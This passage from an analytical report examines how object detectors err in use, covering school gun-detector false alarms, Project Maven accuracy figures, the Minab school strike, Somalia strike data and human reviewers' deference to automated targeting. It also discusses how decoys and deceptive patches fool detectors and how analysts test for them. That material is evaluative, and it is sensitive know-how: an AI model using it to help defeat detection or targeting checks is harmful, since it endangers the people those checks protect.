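The choice of uncertainty measure seems to matter little. In abstention tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods scored within 0.03 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Acting on flags for unfamiliar inputs can take a lot of work. The least accurate of the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined correctly classified 69% of the real images at similar angles. Passing the images it flagged to an analyst would raise its accuracy on the rest to 76%, but the analyst would have to check 406 of 1,345 images. On the clean simulated images,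 the analyst would have to check 891 of 1,345, of which the network had already classified 98% correctly.

Referring low-confidence detections to an analyst does not help when the system misses a vehicle, because there is no detection to refer. It also does not help with a decoy that scores 0.95, because the score is too high to trigger a referral. An opponent may even want the system to refer more detections, because checking harmless objects wastes the analyst's time, just as checking decoys does.

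### Removing a suspected cause

The most direct way to investigate an error is to change one thing in the image and run the detector again. An analyst who suspects shade can brighten the shaded area. If the score for "lorry" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the shade was at least part of the problem. Blanking the background tests whether the detector relies on clutter. Covering a suspicious pattern or slightly resizing the image tests for a deceptive patch, since a small change in size stopped one of RAND's patches from working.

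Each edit can also introduce its own error; for example, brightening can erase a dark car. Applying the same edit to vehicles the detector normally recognises shows how much of the score change comes from the edit itself.

Two causes can also hide each other. Suppose a lorry under a net in deep shade scores 0.30. Brightening the image or covering the net with plain colour raises the score to 0.45, and doing both raises it to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, neither edit alone recovers the lorry, so an analyst who tries them one at a time might wrongly dismiss both explanations. Li and colleagues found this kind of interaction in all eight radar networks they tested, where clutter and target together added more to the score than the sum of their separate contributions.

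These tests show what the detector responded to, but not why it was there. A tarpaulin that keeps rain off a load has the same effect on the score as one meant to hide the load. To infer intent, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the same covering appearing on many vehicles soon after a series of drone strikes.

An opponent who expects analysts to test a detection by editing the image can try to design a patch that passes, but a good decoy can pass without being designed for the test. If an analyst blanks out everything except an inflatable tank and the confidence score stays at 0.9, the detector was responding to the object's own shape, as it would with a real tank. Further edits of the same image are unlikely to expose the decoy, so the analyst needs evidence from another sensor.

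## Errors of systems in use by schools and armed forces

Most public knowledge of detectors in use comes from incidents. An incident can show how an error happened and how people responded, but not how often such errors occur. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how many images the software checked and how many real objects it missed, and its users seldom publish either number.

### Gun detectors in schools

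Several companies sell software that scans video from a school's existing security cameras for guns. When it flags a possible gun, a person is supposed to check the image before police respond. Two false alarms in late 2025 got past that check in different ways.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook an empty crisp packet for a gun. Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, had been eating Doritos outside after football practice. Omnilert said its reviewers had passed the image to the school district's safety team because it resembled a gun. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and found no weapon.

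Omnilert later acknowledged a false alarm but said the process had worked as intended. That is hard to accept for the process as a whole, because the district's reviewers corrected the software's mistake and this still didn't stop the police response. More training images might have prevented the alert, but the human check needed better communication to be effective.

In December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, and the school locked down. In this case, the company's reviewers had seen the image and forwarded the alert. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told *The Washington Post* that the student had held the clarinet like a rifle, and that neither the company nor the school considered the alert an error. ZeroEyes said its customers want an alert if there is any doubt.

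Under this report's definitions, both alerts were false alarms, whatever the companies' policy. The policy is still defensible as a choice of threshold. Someone who would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss should forward any image with more than a 1% chance of showing a gun. But that calculation has to include the danger of sending armed police to a child holding a snack or a musical instrument.

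The opposite error had happened in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, when Omnilert's software did not detect the gun a student used to kill another student in the cafeteria and then himself. The company and the school district said the positions of the shooter and the cameras had kept the software from getting a clear enough view. According to the district, the software later raised an alarm over the guns of arriving police.

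Omnilert's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, retraining the detector might not have helped. From the school's point of view, the detector still missed the gun. A test that counted only clearly visible guns would leave out such cases, just as some military tests leave out vehicles under nets. Human reviewers could not help either, because they had no alert to check.

### What Project Maven is

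The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. In video from small ScanEagle drones, the first version drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings and tracked them. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes how the team connected it to Minotaur, a program that put each object on a map. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested.

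News reports often confuse two things now called Maven. One is a set of detectors from several companies. The other is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which combines the detectors' results with other intelligence. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map that outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and protected places such as schools in blue. The system can also suggest targets and weapons, and includes a language model. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, put the number of user accounts at more than 25,000.

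An error in the Smart System can therefore come from a detector or from a database. The map can show a vehicle that a detector misidentified or a building that somebody entered in the database years ago.

Manson also gives an early example of how the choice of classes limits a detector. Objects in drone video can be as small as three pixels, and Microsoft, one of the contractors, found finer classes too difficult and reduced them to "people" and "vehicles". A detector with those classes could label every object correctly without distinguishing a soldier from a child. Manson says the algorithms later improved and that this case does not represent the current ones.

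### Where the 60% figure comes from

News reports in 2026 still said that Maven identifies about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times credits these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also credits Bloomberg and adds that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Bloomberg report is most likely Manson's article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Pierson also cites. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, and no newer measurement of Maven's accuracy appears to be public.

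Maven's first trial in the Middle East, in December 2017, produced a similar number, but it is a separate result:

| Correct identifications | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| About 60%, then about 80% | First trial on drone video, December 2017 |
| Below 30%, at times below 10% | First generation of models, in new terrain |
| About 60% (analysts 84%) | Tests published in 2024 |
| Below 30% | Snow or other difficult conditions, published in 2024 |

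In the 2017 trial, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% in just over a week as the team updated the algorithm six times. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, explained that the place had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as unfamiliar animals. This was a distribution shift, and local images apparently corrected much of it. The second row comes from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

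Reports that repeat the figure for bad conditions disagree about which conditions it covers. Most apply it to snow, but Air Force Times applies it to bad weather or poor visibility in general. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, applies it to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Snow is more plausible than desert if, as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports, Maven's training images were mostly of deserts and it did worse elsewhere.

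Even the main comparison is hard to interpret, because the later accounts don't give the number of images, the types of object or the time the analysts had. A percentage of correct identifications also doesn't account for false alarms on empty ground, or for speed. If analysts search an area with 100 vehicles and find 84, while the software searches ten such areas in the same time and finds 600 of 1,000, the software misses a larger share but finds far more vehicles. Whether that is useful depends on how many rocks and farm vehicles it also reports by mistake.

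### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had been inside the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

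Most of the reporting points to an old record as the cause, although many people immediately suspected AI because the US had used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the record. The imagery was seven years old, according to *The New York Times*.

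This failure differs from a detector misreading an image. A detector that labelled the structure in a new photograph "building" with a score of 0.99 would have been right. But the important fact was who used the building, and its roof might not have shown that. A better-calibrated score for "building" would not have helped, and a more accurate detector would have helped only if someone had also set it to detect signs of a school.

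Software may still have contributed to the strike. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also quotes officials who blamed human error. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed a Bloomberg report that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

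These accounts are compatible. A program that ranks targets from a database will rank an outdated entry along with the rest, and a commander may take that entry's place on the list as a sign that someone has checked it. An old mistake would then look like a new finding, and the commander would be relying too much on AI even if every detector in the system worked perfectly.

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. In October it said that the investigation was continuing. However, officials told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months, and advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. There is still no official explanation of what Maven contributed or whether any detector examined a recent image of the site. It is also unclear whether commanders used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Congress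 was considering measures to force the report's release.

### Airwars and the strikes in Somalia

Because Minab is one case, it can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published a version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, which cover the two years on either side:

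| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

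The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weaker than the evidence that there were more of them. The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose by about 6 or 7 percentage points, but there were so few strikes that the difference has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone. A few strikes with many deaths could also explain most of the rise in deaths per strike.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. At about the same time, lower-ranking commanders gained the authority to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

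The comparison can't separate these causes, as the study acknowledges. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes made without it under the same rules. Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion from these data, but the data also don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

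Maven could also have increased civilian deaths without making any errors, and accuracy figures would not reflect the increase. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster. If it led to twice as many strikes, and each strike killed as many civilians on average as before, civilian deaths would double.

The military's own records may not be good enough to establish whether a detector was used in a strike, let alone whether it erred. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the Central Command official who later discussed the tyres on Russian bombers, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used it in the targeting,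 and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore meant.

### The case for wider use

Pierson, the former intelligence official who wants computer vision fielded quickly, argues that it is already mature for detecting changes in a place and tracking objects over time, and that institutions are holding it back. Pierson wants software to search all imagery first and analysts to scan by hand only where there is a special reason, so that they can spend their time working out what a detection means.

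The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is arguably the best military example. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a program comparing old and new images could have flagged. Human reviewers should have checked the target before the strike and could have asked for such a comparison. It is unclear whether they did.

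A program of this kind would have needed only to detect that the site had changed, which is easier than recognising a school. Somebody would still have had to find out why, since armies also build walls and entrances. Many other sites would have changed in seven years too. If the program had flagged 600 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst ten minutes to check, the work would have taken 100 hours, or ten hours each for ten analysts. A simpler check would have needed no computer vision, because the school had a website and appeared in business listings. Some experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software should compare targets with public maps automatically.

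Maven also appears to have found things people missed. Manson reports that in Ukraine it helped American analysts locate Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could, and that Ukrainian forces hit one 18 minutes after receiving its position. This account comes from people involved, not from a measured comparison, but software that searches large areas quickly should do well at this task.

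During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, which a test would count as a success, but people wrongly inferred that the vehicle was a threat.

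"Mature" therefore has to mean mature for a particular task. Pierson partly accepts this, noting that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while an attack may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Pierson also warns that models trained on fixed sets of images quickly become outdated as opponents change their equipment. There is a strong case for using software to detect changes and direct analysts to them. The case for making manual searches the exception is much weaker when an opponent hides vehicles, given Ukrainian reports that automatic targeting misses most camouflaged targets.

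### Do reviewers correct the machine or defer to it?

Human reviewers sometimes correct or overrule these systems. In Maven's first trial, analysts corrected misidentified objects, which helped improve the software. Security staff in Baltimore County overruled a detector. Pierson complains that American analysts still trust automation too little and check by hand even where models do better, because they are personally responsible for their conclusions.

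The best-known account of human reviewers deferring to a system concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars spent 20 seconds on each target and described the human contribution as no more than "a stamp of approval". Lavender identified targets from their apparent links to Hamas, not by finding objects in images, so the account is only indirect evidence about detectors. It does show that required human approval can involve little scrutiny when reviewers have many cases and little time.

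American reviewers could face similar pressure. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person working on the Iran campaign did in two weeks what would once have taken 50 to 100 people six months, and covered twice as many targets, about 2,000. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting the product and may have been counting only part of the work, but five minutes is not enough to find out whether a building has become a school, unless someone else has already done so. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control over such decisions. Shanahan, Maven's founding director, also sees a risk that people will rely too much on machine output and cut their review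 short.

None of these accounts gives the share of wrong detections that reviewers reject, which would settle the question. That share can't be inferred from a high rate of agreement. If 95 of 100 detections are right, a reviewer who approves all of them without looking is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. An armed force could measure the share by secretly adding known false detections, such as photographs of decoys or civilian lorries, to the reviewers' ordinary work. It should also record how often they reject real targets, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

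An analyst who checks only the boxes Maven draws can't find the vehicles it missed. Using the figures from 2024, suppose Maven finds 60% of vehicles and an analyst recognises 84% of any vehicles shown. If the analyst checks only Maven's boxes and the two make independent errors, together they find 50%, fewer than the 84% the analyst would find alone. If the analyst also searches the whole image and the force follows up whatever either of them reports, they find 94%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a vehicle under a net is hard for both to find, but whether the analyst searches the whole image still makes a large difference.
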